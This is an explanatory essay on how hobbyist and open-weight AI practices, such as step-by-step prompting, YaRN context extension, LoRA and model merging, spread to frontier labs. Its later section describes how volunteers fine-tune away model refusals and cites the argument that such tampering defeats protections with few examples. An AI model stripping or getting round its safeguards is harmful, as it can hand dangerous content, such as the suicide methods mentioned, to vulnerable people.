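# How practices from hobbyist and open-weight AI communities reach frontier labs and regulators

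## The venues, the labs and how to tell that a practice has moved

Hobbyist AI communities are loose groups of volunteers who download AI models, alter them, write software around them and share the results online. They gathered around text-generating models from about 2020 and grew fast once companies began publishing models that people could run on their own machines. Some of the volunteers' early practices later appeared in the products of the largest AI companies, including ways of wording a request, methods for handling longer documents and programs that let a model work through a task by itself. Companies and governments were less receptive to other practices, or more divided over them, including removing a model's trained refusals and using models for sexual role-play. The evidence on whether companies took practices from hobbyists or came to them another way varies a good deal from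 case to case.

### Open and closed models

A language model learns from text by adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and people can use it only through a service that the developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February 2026, divides the range from closed to open into seven levels of access. GPT-5 falls near the middle, because OpenAI let customers train it further for their own purposes without giving them its weights. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training data and code.

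A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. After release, the developer also cannot see how people use the model, so it cannot spot abuse or trace the source.

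Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data, and the resulting model is called a fine-tune. Developers use fine-tuning, among other things, to teach a model refusals, which are responses that decline a request. Anyone who has the weights can use the same method to undo that training. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim supplement to the expert assessment, reports that researchers have reversed even protections meant to resist such tampering, using fewer than 100 training examples. An open-weight model altered so that it rarely or never refuses is called an uncensored model.

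An agent is a model that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages. It often runs in an agent loop, a program that keeps calling the model on the same goal until a stopping condition is met. Many agents show a permission prompt, a request that the user approve an action before it runs. Some agents run continuously, such as OpenClaw, a personal assistant that began as one developer's side project.

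The open-weight and hobbyist communities overlap much less than their names suggest, because large companies also publish model weights. Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models, and several of them publish weights. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Google has its Gemma family. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but in 2026 offered Muse Spark only through its own services, according to a revised version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025). Many of the strongest open-weight models come from large Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Still, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a count in which the number of organisations and people publishing open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number publishing closed ones.

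The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models has also shrunk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model trailed the best public closed one by about three months. This probably matters a great deal for the movement of practices, because a trick that a volunteer works out on a model close to the frontier now has a fair chance of working on a lab's own model, which was far less likely in 2020.

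### Where hobbyists work, and under what rules

The volunteers meet in a few kinds of places, including model hosts, which store weights and let anyone publish a variant. The best known, Hugging Face, has more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models, according to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. He gave those figures when he announced an agreement to buy the company for about $12.9 billion (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, September 2026), and he promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia hardware. By August 2026 users had published more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to a Hugging Face count cited in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. Civitai is a smaller host known for image models.

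Code hosts, above all GitHub, hold the software that runs models, fine-tunes them or turns them into agents. On forums, people compare results and ask for help. The forum that comes up most often in this history is r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community whose members run and adapt open models on their own hardware. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined it to learn why people adopt such models and how they solve the problems that follow. Much of the daily work also happens on chat servers, mostly on Discord. Search engines do not index those conversations, so it is hard to establish later who had an idea first.

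Few rules bind these venues, but developers can attach conditions through a licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, while Meta placed more restrictions on Llama. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reported on the rules of ten leading developers, which appeared either in terms of service or in model licences. All ten published what they allowed and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules. Enforcement is harder for downloadable models, since a developer that cannot observe use will seldom learn of a breach. A licence probably restrains a company with lawyers and customers more than a pseudonymous volunteer.

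The hosts have their own rules. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* prohibits projects designed for, or encouraging, the use of AI to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. GitHub judges a project in context, including its configuration, marketing, documentation and links to outside sites, so it can treat two projects with nearly identical code differently. *Announcing our new Community Policy* describes Hugging Face's content policy as based on consent, and *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* explains that users can flag material and label it as not suitable for all audiences.

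Such rules are hard to apply to model files because the same weights serve many purposes. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. In early October 2026 the company took down a model whose name advertised offensive cyber use, but *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that others marketed in much the same way stayed up. The company did not explain the difference. A file removed from one host can also remain available on another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced image models from Civitai to copies that users had reuploaded to Hugging Face. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, takedowns are a real barrier to casual users, but a determined person can usually find another copy.

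General law applies throughout, and regulators have begun using it to put pressure on hosts as well as individuals. After warnings from eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, Hugging Face changed its terms to require everyone who uploads a model to take steps to reduce the risk of its use for child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company must now enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, or face possible penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The European Commission has also looked into a report about image-abuse tools on the site, according to the regulatory news service MLex.

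Frontier labs face all of these constraints and some others. They run their closed models themselves, so they can watch for breaches of their usage policies and cut off accounts. Bengio and colleagues report that by November 2025 at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks describing how they will test and restrict their most capable models. Much in those frameworks is voluntary, and one study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories of a European code of practice that commits them to tracking and reporting serious incidents. Labs also have large customers and reputations to lose, and they have to answer for what they sell to customers such as banks, whereas a volunteer can abandon an experiment days after publishing it. This is a good reason to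 expect hobbyists to try risky things first, whether or not anyone copies them.

### Four outcomes

When a practice from a hobbyist venue comes to the attention of a lab or a regulator, it can meet with four responses.

Absorbing a practice means adopting it largely unchanged. For example, a lab absorbs a forum user's method for letting models read longer texts when it builds that method intact into its own model.

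Filtering a practice means adopting only part of it, or adopting it with new limits. For example, a lab might sell an agent that works through a task unaided but require the user's approval before it acts. Some developers had added such confirmation steps by late 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Normalizing a practice means treating it as ordinary or default when it was once treated as unsafe or exceptional. A company does this if it used to warn users about a setting, such as letting an agent run commands without asking, and then makes that setting the default.

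Excluding a practice means refusing, banning or withdrawing it. For example, after an official warning from eSafety, a British company withdrew three "nudify" services from Australia. These services generate fake nude pictures of real people.

Normalizing can accompany absorbing or filtering because it describes a change of attitude, while the other terms describe what an organisation does with the practice. A lab can filter and normalize a practice in the same release by confining an agent to a sealed-off part of the computer, then letting it run without permission prompts by default. Whether this makes users safer depends on how good the confinement is. Organisations can also respond differently to the same practice at the same time, as when a host bans something that a lab sells.

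### What would show that a practice moved

Suppose volunteers publish a technique in March and a lab ships something similar in September. The lab may have copied them, as the volunteers will tend to conclude, but at least three other explanations would fit the same facts.

Labs and hobbyists may invent the same practice independently. They read the same research papers and run into the same obstacles, so an obvious remedy will occur to more than one person. A lab may also have worked on its version for a year before announcing it, so that the public dates give the wrong order.

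A practice may also have travelled from the labs to the hobbyists. Volunteers depend on companies for models, and *Open AI in the Wild* advises model producers to make new releases work with community tools from the first day, so that volunteers can spend less time on repairs and more on new ideas. The order of release suggests this direction for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which had comparable results on a number of benchmarks, in January 2025.

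Hobbyists and labs may also take up the same practice because of a common cause, most likely better models. An agent loop that drifts off task with a weak model may finish the job with a strong one. If a new generation of models makes loops useful, hobbyists and labs will both adopt them within months, possibly without learning from each other. The common source can also be a university. Stokel-Walker notes that the method behind many uncensored models draws on a 2024 paper by the researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues, so even a practice that seems to have started on the forums can have academic origins.

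Kinds of evidence differ in how many of these explanations they rule out, and that gives a rough ranking, strongest first.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit credit in a lab's paper, code or product page | The lab knew the hobbyist work and connects its own work to it | How much the lab kept, and whether it would have got there anyway |
| Hiring or acquisition | The lab wanted the person or the project | Whether the practice itself entered a product |
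| Usage data | Many people had taken up the practice, so the lab had reason to notice | Whether the lab acted on that demand |
| Dated precedence | Hobbyists published first | Private work at the lab, or a source that both sides shared |
| Mere resemblance | Two practices look alike | Direction and cause |

Usage data are stronger evidence than an earlier date, because a post can be early and unread. But nobody can count the people running an open-weight model at home, so the figures are usually downloads or published derivatives, and one enthusiast can account for many of either. Acquisitions can also mislead. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face shows how much a company will pay for a venue, but not whether any particular practice went from that venue into Nvidia's own models.

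A lab's version of a practice is much less likely to be an independent invention if it shares a hobbyist tool's odd name, arbitrary default value or bug than if the two share only a general idea. Missing credit proves little, because a lab can comfortably thank a volunteer for a mathematical trick but has good reason not to mention lessons learned from a community that makes sexual chatbots. Respectable practices will therefore be easier to trace than disreputable ones, even if labs borrowed equally from both.

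### Lead users and normalized deviance

Scholars were studying innovation by users, and the gradual decline of safety standards, long before anyone could download a language model. In *Lead Users* (1986), Eric von Hippel, a management scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addressed a problem in market research, which is that ordinary customers cannot say much about a very new kind of product because they have no experience of needing it. He proposed studying people whose strong present needs will become general months or years later, and who stand to gain a lot from a solution. Such people often develop a solution themselves rather than wait for a manufacturer. In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), von Hippel argued that product development by users is "frequent, pervasive, and important", contrary to the common assumption that making new products is the producer's job.

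The description suits hobbyists well. Somebody trying to run a large model on one home graphics card feels the cost of memory sooner and more sharply than a customer whose provider pays for the hardware. If the need later becomes widespread, a producer has a reason to meet it and a working prototype to study. But we can identify a lead user with confidence only once the rest of the market has followed, and by then the hundreds of hobbyist experiments that led nowhere have been forgotten. Some hobbyist needs may never become widespread. The theory also concerns only demand, so it can explain why a producer would adopt a practice but not whether the practice is safe.

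The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, made the term "normalization of deviance" famous in a 1996 book. It describes the process by which departures from a norm become ingrained in an organisation. The O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets had shown damage on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers applied fixes, including a heat-resistant putty, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back. Before the last launch, engineers warned about the cold but lacked the data to persuade managers.

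Times Higher Education reports that the apparent violations were consistent with NASA's own rules, although Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules. It also reports that engineers and managers had together reached a view of the situation that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". Each safe flight made the next exception easier to accept.

A volunteer who switches off an agent's permission prompts breaks no organisation's norm, so Vaughan's concept does not apply. It could apply to a lab that first requires prompts and then relaxes the requirement, depending on the lab's reasons. If the lab tested the change or added another safeguard, it may have learned that the old rule was too strict. If it relaxed the rule mainly because many people already skip the prompts and little has gone wrong, the case closely resembles that of the O-rings. Telling these cases apart requires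 knowing what warnings the lab had and what it did about them, which outsiders can rarely see in full.

### The claim that labs frequently borrow

The *Second Key Update*, an official document published in November 2025 under the chairmanship of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats the flow of practices from open to closed developers as established. It states that techniques and risk-mitigation practices developed for open-weight models are "frequently adopted by proprietary developers", and that improvements in closed systems often inform open research.

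Neither half of the statement has a citation. The seven references just before it belong to a sentence on the benefits of open-weight models for research, access and transparency. The document does not name a technique that moved or a company that adopted one, and it does not define "frequently". The closest it comes to an example is an earlier mention of open-source initiatives that release data and recipes for training models on human feedback. That passage cites two works, but it covers only the publication of this material, not whether any closed developer used it. The works come from Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute with paid staff.

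Even if the claim were well documented, it would be about open-weight developers, a group that includes Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI itself. A lab that borrows from DeepSeek has borrowed from a competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published three months later, has a section on open-weight models that does not include the statement. As evidence about hobbyists, the statement amounts to expert opinion from people who were well placed to know of cases but named none.

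## Techniques taken from hobbyist code, 2020 to 2025

At least one transfer from a hobbyist forum to a frontier lab is well documented. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a method that began as a post on r/LocalLLaMA to help them read long documents, and OpenAI's documentation cites the paper that grew out of that post. The transfer is easy to trace partly because the method is mathematical and nobody is embarrassed by it. Other harmless techniques, including the best-known hobbyist discovery, are less well documented.

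### Step-by-step prompting

GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to selected users in mid-2020, was bad at arithmetic. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and does a fixed amount of computation for each. If it writes out intermediate results before answering, it can use them in later passes through the network instead of having to do the whole calculation in a single pass.

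Many people first met GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Its maker, Latitude, offered paying players a GPT-3-based model named Dragon. Players could type anything to the game's characters, and some gave them arithmetic problems. *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, an index kept by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, lists several 2020 threads from the message board 4chan in which players got characters to work through problems step by step. The index gives no exact date for the threads, but it dates two Twitter posts by a user named KaryoKleptid to 17 July 2020. The posts describe teaching GPT-3 to check possible answers one by one, as a loop in a computer program would.

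It was already hard to know how far to trust such posts. Kaj Sotala (2020), in *Collection of GPT-3 results*, listed an image-board post in which an AI Dungeon character used her fake wolf ears to explain formal logic, and warned that the post could be a fake. Even a genuine screenshot could mislead, because players could press a "redo" button until they liked the answer. Zachary Robertson (2020) kept a better record in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, publishing his transcripts and noting where he had asked for a second attempt. He got GPT-3 to add up a list by having one copy of the model return the first item and another keep a running total. He called the idea unoriginal. A reader who tried something similar on default settings had no success, and Robertson replied that the user had to keep correcting the model, so much of the skill still came from the human.

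Gwern (2021), in *NN Inner Monologue*, dates the discovery to these players and other early GPT-3 users in July 2020, and says that academic groups later "rediscovered" it. He also offers a simple explanation of why it helps. A model that gets each step right with probability p gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. Over five steps, a model that is 90% reliable at each step succeeds about 59% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable succeeds about 95% of the time. Breaking a problem into easier steps raises p, and that gain compounds over the steps.

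The players' work entered the research literature in February 2021, when Reynolds and McDonell credited KaryoKleptid and Robertson by name in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* and observed that people had mostly shared successful prompting methods on blogs and social media. In the demonstrations they cited, a person had to guide the model through each step. Reynolds and McDonell proposed replacing that guidance with a general phrase, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", then inserting "Thus, the correct answer is" to force a conclusion. They gave worked examples but no test scores. Latitude described a related method the same year in *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities*. Its staff showed GPT-3 a few examples with a line headed "reason" between the input and the output, and the model then wrote its own reason before answering.

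At the end of 2021, in Google's first paper on the subject, *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model would write that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, before giving 86. They trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while the accuracy of those with one rose steadily with model size. The method also worked without further training. After seeing four worked examples, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 20.1% of a set of polynomials correctly with a scratchpad and 8.8% without.

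Nye and colleagues cite neither the 2020 posts nor Reynolds and McDonell. They place their work in an older line of research on networks that can vary how long they compute and networks that learn to execute programs.

In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, also at Google, published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Instead of training a model, they put a few problems with written-out solutions before the question, much as Latitude had done, and measured the effect across many tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that Google's largest PaLM model solved rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning, which suggests that the order matters and that the extra text does more than help the model recall relevant knowledge.

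A later revision of that paper names three forerunners, all academic or corporate: Wang Ling and colleagues in 2017, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI in 2021, and Google's own scratchpad work. It cites Reynolds and McDonell only for the point that results vary with the choice of examples. Someone on the team therefore knew of a paper that credits the AI Dungeon players, but there is no evidence that anyone on the team knew of it before they had the idea.

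The link is firmer for a third paper, by a team from the University of Tokyo and Google. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the worked examples and added "Let's think step by step". This raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. They then extracted the answer with a second prompt beginning "Therefore, the answer is", a method that closely resembles Reynolds and McDonell's. Kojima and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell and, when comparing wordings, tested and credited the pair's own sentence, which scored 72.2%.

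A documented path runs from the players to Reynolds and McDonell, and from them to a paper with Google co-authors. For the two earlier Google papers, the record shows only that the players were first. Independent invention is easy to believe, since Ling and colleagues had already trained a model on written-out solutions in 2017, and schoolteachers have asked pupils to show their working for much longer. The players seem to have been the first to find that a general-purpose model would show its working on request.

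Research papers have mostly continued to credit Google. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still attributes the scratchpad to Nye and colleagues. In April 2026 The Atlantic instead credited 4chan players, in an article headed "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". That overstates the players' part, because they trained no models, while the reasoning models that labs have sold since 2024 are "specially trained", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Labs certainly adopted step-by-step working, but they could have learned it from several sources.

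### The LLaMA leak and the "No Moat" memo

AI Dungeon players could change only the words they sent, because GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's machines. Volunteers got much more to work with after 24 February 2023, when Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the weights.

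On 10 March 2023 Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It relied on quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. The smallest LLaMA model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at roughly 4 bits. Quantization already existed, but Gerganov put it in a free program that other volunteers could read and alter. Within weeks, volunteers had a capable model, software to run it, and a place to compare results, the subreddit r/LocalLLaMA.

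Labs eventually had to take hobbyist software into account. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it listed llama.cpp among the projects it had worked with before the launch and supplied most of the weights already quantized to about 4 bits. OpenAI was adapting its product to a hobbyist tool, which falls short of copying a technique from one.

People often cite a leaked Google memo, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", as proof that labs were learning from volunteers. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, published it in May 2023. The author was a Google engineer, whom Bloomberg later identified as Luke Sernau. He argued that volunteers were overtaking Google in speed and cost, and that with about $100 and a 13-billion-parameter model they were doing things Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He wanted Google to learn from this outside work and collaborate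 with the people doing it.

The memo is good evidence that at least one person inside a frontier lab was following hobbyist work closely, since it gives an almost day-by-day chronology of the weeks after the leak. It is weak evidence of adoption, because it recommends that Google take up outside methods, which implies that its author thought Google had not yet done so. The memo also did not set policy. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that July that the memo was genuine and that he disagreed with its conclusions.

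### Longer documents, from Reddit to gpt-oss

The leaked LLaMA models could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 English words. Volunteers wanted longer conversations and stories but could not afford to train a new model. The obstacle was the way the models encoded word order.

LLaMA uses rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology introduced in 2021. To decide how much one token should influence another, the model compares two lists of d numbers, one for each token. Rotary encoding groups the d numbers into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as a point on a flat plane. For the token at position m, it rotates pair number i by the angle m·θᵢ, where

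θᵢ = b^(−2i/d), for i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

and the base b is normally 10,000. When the model compares two rotated points, the result depends only on the difference between their angles, and therefore on how far apart the tokens are.

The pairs rotate at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. LLaMA has d = 128 and so 64 pairs. The fastest makes a full turn every 6.3 tokens, which helps distinguish nearby tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,400 tokens. EleutherAI, a research group that began among volunteers on Discord, calls the number of tokens per turn the pair's wavelength, which equals 2π·b^(2i/d). During training on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair covers less than 4% of its circle. In a text of 16,384 tokens, it reaches angles that never occurred in training, and the output quickly turns to nonsense.

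The first remedy was position interpolation, which divides every position by s, the ratio of the new length to the old. Going from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens makes s = 8, so the last token gets the angles that position 2,048 had before. A hobbyist known as kaiokendev and a team at Meta led by Shouyuan Chen reached this idea independently in June 2023. Kaiokendev used it in SuperHOT, a fine-tune aimed at sexual fiction. The Meta team acknowledged kaiokendev's blog post in its paper as concurrent work that it had learned of just before release.

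A drawback of interpolation is that it slows all the rotations equally. With s = 8, the fastest pair turns only 7 degrees between one token and the next, down from 57. At the end of June, a Reddit user named bloc97, who had read both the SuperHOT posts and Meta's paper, posted *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size* on r/LocalLLaMA. He argued that uniform slowing would keep the network from telling the order of tokens that are very close together. "NTK" stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn. One of its results is that networks have trouble learning fine detail if the input contains no fast-changing components.

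He proposed leaving the positions alone and changing the base to

b′ = b·s^(d/(d−2))

The exponent is chosen so that the slowest pair slows down by exactly s. That pair has i = d/2 − 1, so its frequency is b^(−(d−2)/d). Setting b′^(−(d−2)/d) equal to b^(−(d−2)/d)/s and solving for b′ gives the formula. The fastest pair has i = 0 and does not slow down, because any base to the power zero is 1. The pairs in between slow by s^(2i/(d−2)), with the slowdown increasing toward the slow end. For LLaMA with s = 8, the exponent is 128/126, or about 1.016, which multiplies the base by about 8.27 and raises it to about 82,700.

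A user could therefore extend a model's context window by editing one number. According to bloc97, this worked without fine-tuning and raised perplexity, a measure of a model's error in predicting text, only slightly. Within weeks llama.cpp had settings for both the base and the position scale, and the contributor who added them cited kaiokendev, Meta's paper and the Reddit post.

The new base also had a flaw. Some slow pairs never complete a turn during training. The formula slows most of these by less than a factor of s, so at the new length they still reach angles the model didn't see in training. This does limited harm without retraining, but it hinders fine-tuning. cebtenzzre (2023) reported in the llama.cpp discussion *llama: implement YaRN RoPE scaling* that models using the first version did not converge when fine-tuned, which is why bloc97 produced a second.

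The second version adjusts each pair according to its wavelength. Pairs that turn at least 32 times within the original training length keep their frequency, and pairs that don't complete one turn have theirs divided by s. The rest get a blend of the two. With LLaMA's settings, 17 pairs are unchanged, 23 are slowed by the full factor and 24 fall in between.

At the end of August 2023, bloc97 (Bowen Peng) and three co-authors published this work as *YaRN*, short for "yet another RoPE extension method", where RoPE stands for rotary position encoding. They added a step that multiplies the model's comparison scores by (0.1·ln s + 1)², or about 1.46 when s = 8, so that the model concentrates more sharply on the most relevant tokens. The following wavelengths, in tokens, show how the methods differ for LLaMA at s = 8.

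| Pair | Original | Position interpolation | Changed base | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest (i = 0) | 6.3 | 50 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Middle (i = 32) | 628 | 5,030 | 1,810 | 3,330 |
| Slowest (i = 63) | 54,400 | 435,000 | 435,000 | 435,000 |

The version of *YaRN* presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024 reports that the method needed 10% of the training tokens and 40% of the training steps that earlier methods did. The paper also gave companies a citable version of the ideas in the forum posts. It credits kaiokendev for interpolation, bloc97 for the changed base, and emozilla (Jeffrey Quesnelle, another co-author) for a variant that raises s gradually as a text grows.

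*YaRN* lists two models that had already adopted the hobbyists' method, Meta's Code Llama and Alibaba's Qwen 7B. The evidence is better for Qwen, because Alibaba's technical report uses the hobbyists' peculiar name, "NTK-aware interpolation", and cites bloc97. Meta also increased the base of the rotary position embeddings in Code Llama, two months after bloc97's post, but it may have had the idea independently because it didn't use bloc97's formula to choose the value. Meta set the base at 1,000,000 while training on sequences of 16,384 tokens, whereas the formula would have given about 40,900 for an extension to that length from Llama 2's 4,096 tokens.

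Later adopters name YaRN explicitly. DeepSeek used it to extend V3's context window from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 128,000, in two stages of 1,000 training steps each, according to its December 2024 report on the model. Alibaba recommends it to users who want Qwen3 to process more than 32,768 tokens. OpenAI used it to extend the context of the gpt-oss models' full-attention layers to 131,072 tokens, according to the model card, which cites the paper.

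The published settings for gpt-oss support the statement. They stretch an original context length of 4,096 tokens by a factor of 32 and set the limits of the blended zone at 1 and 32 turns. Peng and his co-authors had chosen those limits by experiment for Llama models, and DeepSeek used them as well. The theory doesn't determine these values, so a lab working on its own would have been unlikely to choose the same pair.

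On this evidence, OpenAI adopted the whole method, but two facts limit what this shows about hobbyists' influence. By the time the paper appeared, Peng and Quesnelle belonged to Nous Research, a group that grew out of online volunteer work and later became a company, so the technique had already moved partly out of the forum before any frontier lab cited it. Also, gpt-oss is an open-weight model, whose design OpenAI had to reveal. The company has not disclosed how its closed models handle long texts, so outsiders cannot tell whether they also use YaRN.

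### LoRA, model merging and min-p

LoRA, probably the technique hobbyists use most, came from a lab. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published it in 2021 as a way to fine-tune very large models with less hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a model's weight matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each matrix W and learns a correction to it, the product BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, LoRA adjusts 65,536, or 256 times fewer. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

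Hobbyists took up LoRA, a fine-tuning method from Microsoft, because it let them fine-tune on a single graphics card and share the result as a small file. They used it on image models from late 2022 and on LLaMA within weeks of its leak, for purposes that included removing refusals. The "No Moat" memo said LoRA was getting too little attention at Google, so volunteers may have seen the value of a lab's invention before some labs did. But when a company adopts LoRA now, its popularity on forums is poor evidence that the company learned of it there. Apple described LoRA adapters in its on-device models in 2024, for example, but its engineers could have learned the method from Microsoft's paper.

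Model merging has roots in both hobbyist and research work. To merge models, a developer combines the weights of several fine-tunes into one model without further training, in the simplest case by averaging them. This can work when the fine-tunes share a starting point, because their weights usually stay close enough together for the averaged model to function. *Model Soups* (2022), by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, showed that averaging several fine-tunes could beat the best single one. Later that year, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues treated the difference in weights between a fine-tune and its base model as something a developer could add or subtract to combine skills.

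Hobbyists were merging image models and, from 2023, language models. Many used mergekit, a free tool by the programmer Charles Goddard. They also tried methods that academic papers gave little reason to expect would work, such as stacking layers from two 70-billion-parameter models to make Goliath, a model with about 120 billion. Arcee, a start-up but not a frontier lab, brought in Goddard and mergekit in early 2024.

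The Canadian developer Cohere described merging in its 2025 report on Command A, a model for businesses. Its teams trained separate expert models for areas such as code, mathematics and multilingual work, then merged them into one. This let the teams work in parallel. Cohere's method resembles the academic one much more than it resembles Goliath, and Meta cited academic papers for the model averaging it used in making Llama 3. Hobbyists may have helped by showing every week that merging took little compute and often worked, but the published record can be explained without their influence.

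Min-p sampling, by contrast, certainly came from hobbyists, but its quality is still an open question. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, usually after discarding unlikely tokens to avoid absurd choices. The standard method, top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. In 2023 a developer known as kalomaze proposed discarding any token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. If that fraction is 0.1, the cut-off is 9% when the most likely token has a probability of 90%, and 1% when it has a probability of 10%. The rule is strict when the model is confident and lenient when many continuations are reasonable, which appealed to people writing fiction.

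Min-p spread quickly through llama.cpp and similar programs. Nguyen Nhat Minh and colleagues then tested it in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) and reported better quality and diversity than top-p. The paper earned one of the few talks at a leading conference in 2025. A few months later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025). They found that the original human evaluation had omitted data and contained misapplied statistical tests, and that after correction min-p did not beat the alternatives. Its advantage on the benchmarks disappeared when every method was tuned equally. Nguyen and colleagues had also claimed that 49,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, but they withdrew the figure after it was challenged.

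Many hobbyists still prefer min-p, and they may notice something in long stories that these tests do not measure. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's public interfaces offered a top-p setting but not min-p. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, adding min-p would have helped the companies' customers very little.

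## Models with their refusals removed, 2023 to 2026

Hobbyists who had learned to fine-tune LLaMA soon used the skill to stop models refusing requests. Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, explained in his May 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models* how he had made four such models with between 7 and 30 billion parameters. Volunteers at the time built chat models by training a base model such as LLaMA on answers that ChatGPT had written. Hartford traced the refusals to those answers. Some were themselves refusals, so the new model learned when to refuse and how to word it. Hartford trained his versions so that they would not learn to refuse, adapting the work of someone who had already uncensored another chat model, Vicuna.

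### Hartford's reasons

His first argument was that ChatGPT reflected American popular culture and a progressive outlook, and that other countries, parties and religions deserved models of their own. He also thought refusals got in the way of legitimate uses. Novelists need villains who do terrible things, he said, erotic role-play is legal, and wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one. His third argument was that a model on his own computer should do what he wants, like his toaster or his car. Finally, he argued that anyone who wants to give a model different values needs to start from one without OpenAI's.

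Hartford thought refusals were appropriate in some settings. He called it "unarguably a good thing" for popular web services to resist dangerous questions, and accepted that refusals protect a company legally and politically.

The ownership argument is strongest when only the owner sees the answer, and much weaker when the output is a phishing email to somebody else. The cultural argument depends on people later adding their own values, and Hartford's starting point was less neutral than he suggested because he wanted to remove biased answers as well as refusals. A reader asked in the comments how he could recognize bias without substituting his own.

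Later in 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave a grant that paid for the computing behind another of Hartford's projects, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*. Hartford said the firm had no control over the work. He told the reporter that he had nothing against alignment, by which he meant training a model to follow particular values, but that each service provider should choose those values. Planned Parenthood and a Catholic charity could then run the same model under different rules. When the reporter tried the model without any such rules and asked about suicide, it gave a warning and a hotline number, but it supplied methods when he insisted.

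### A growing supply

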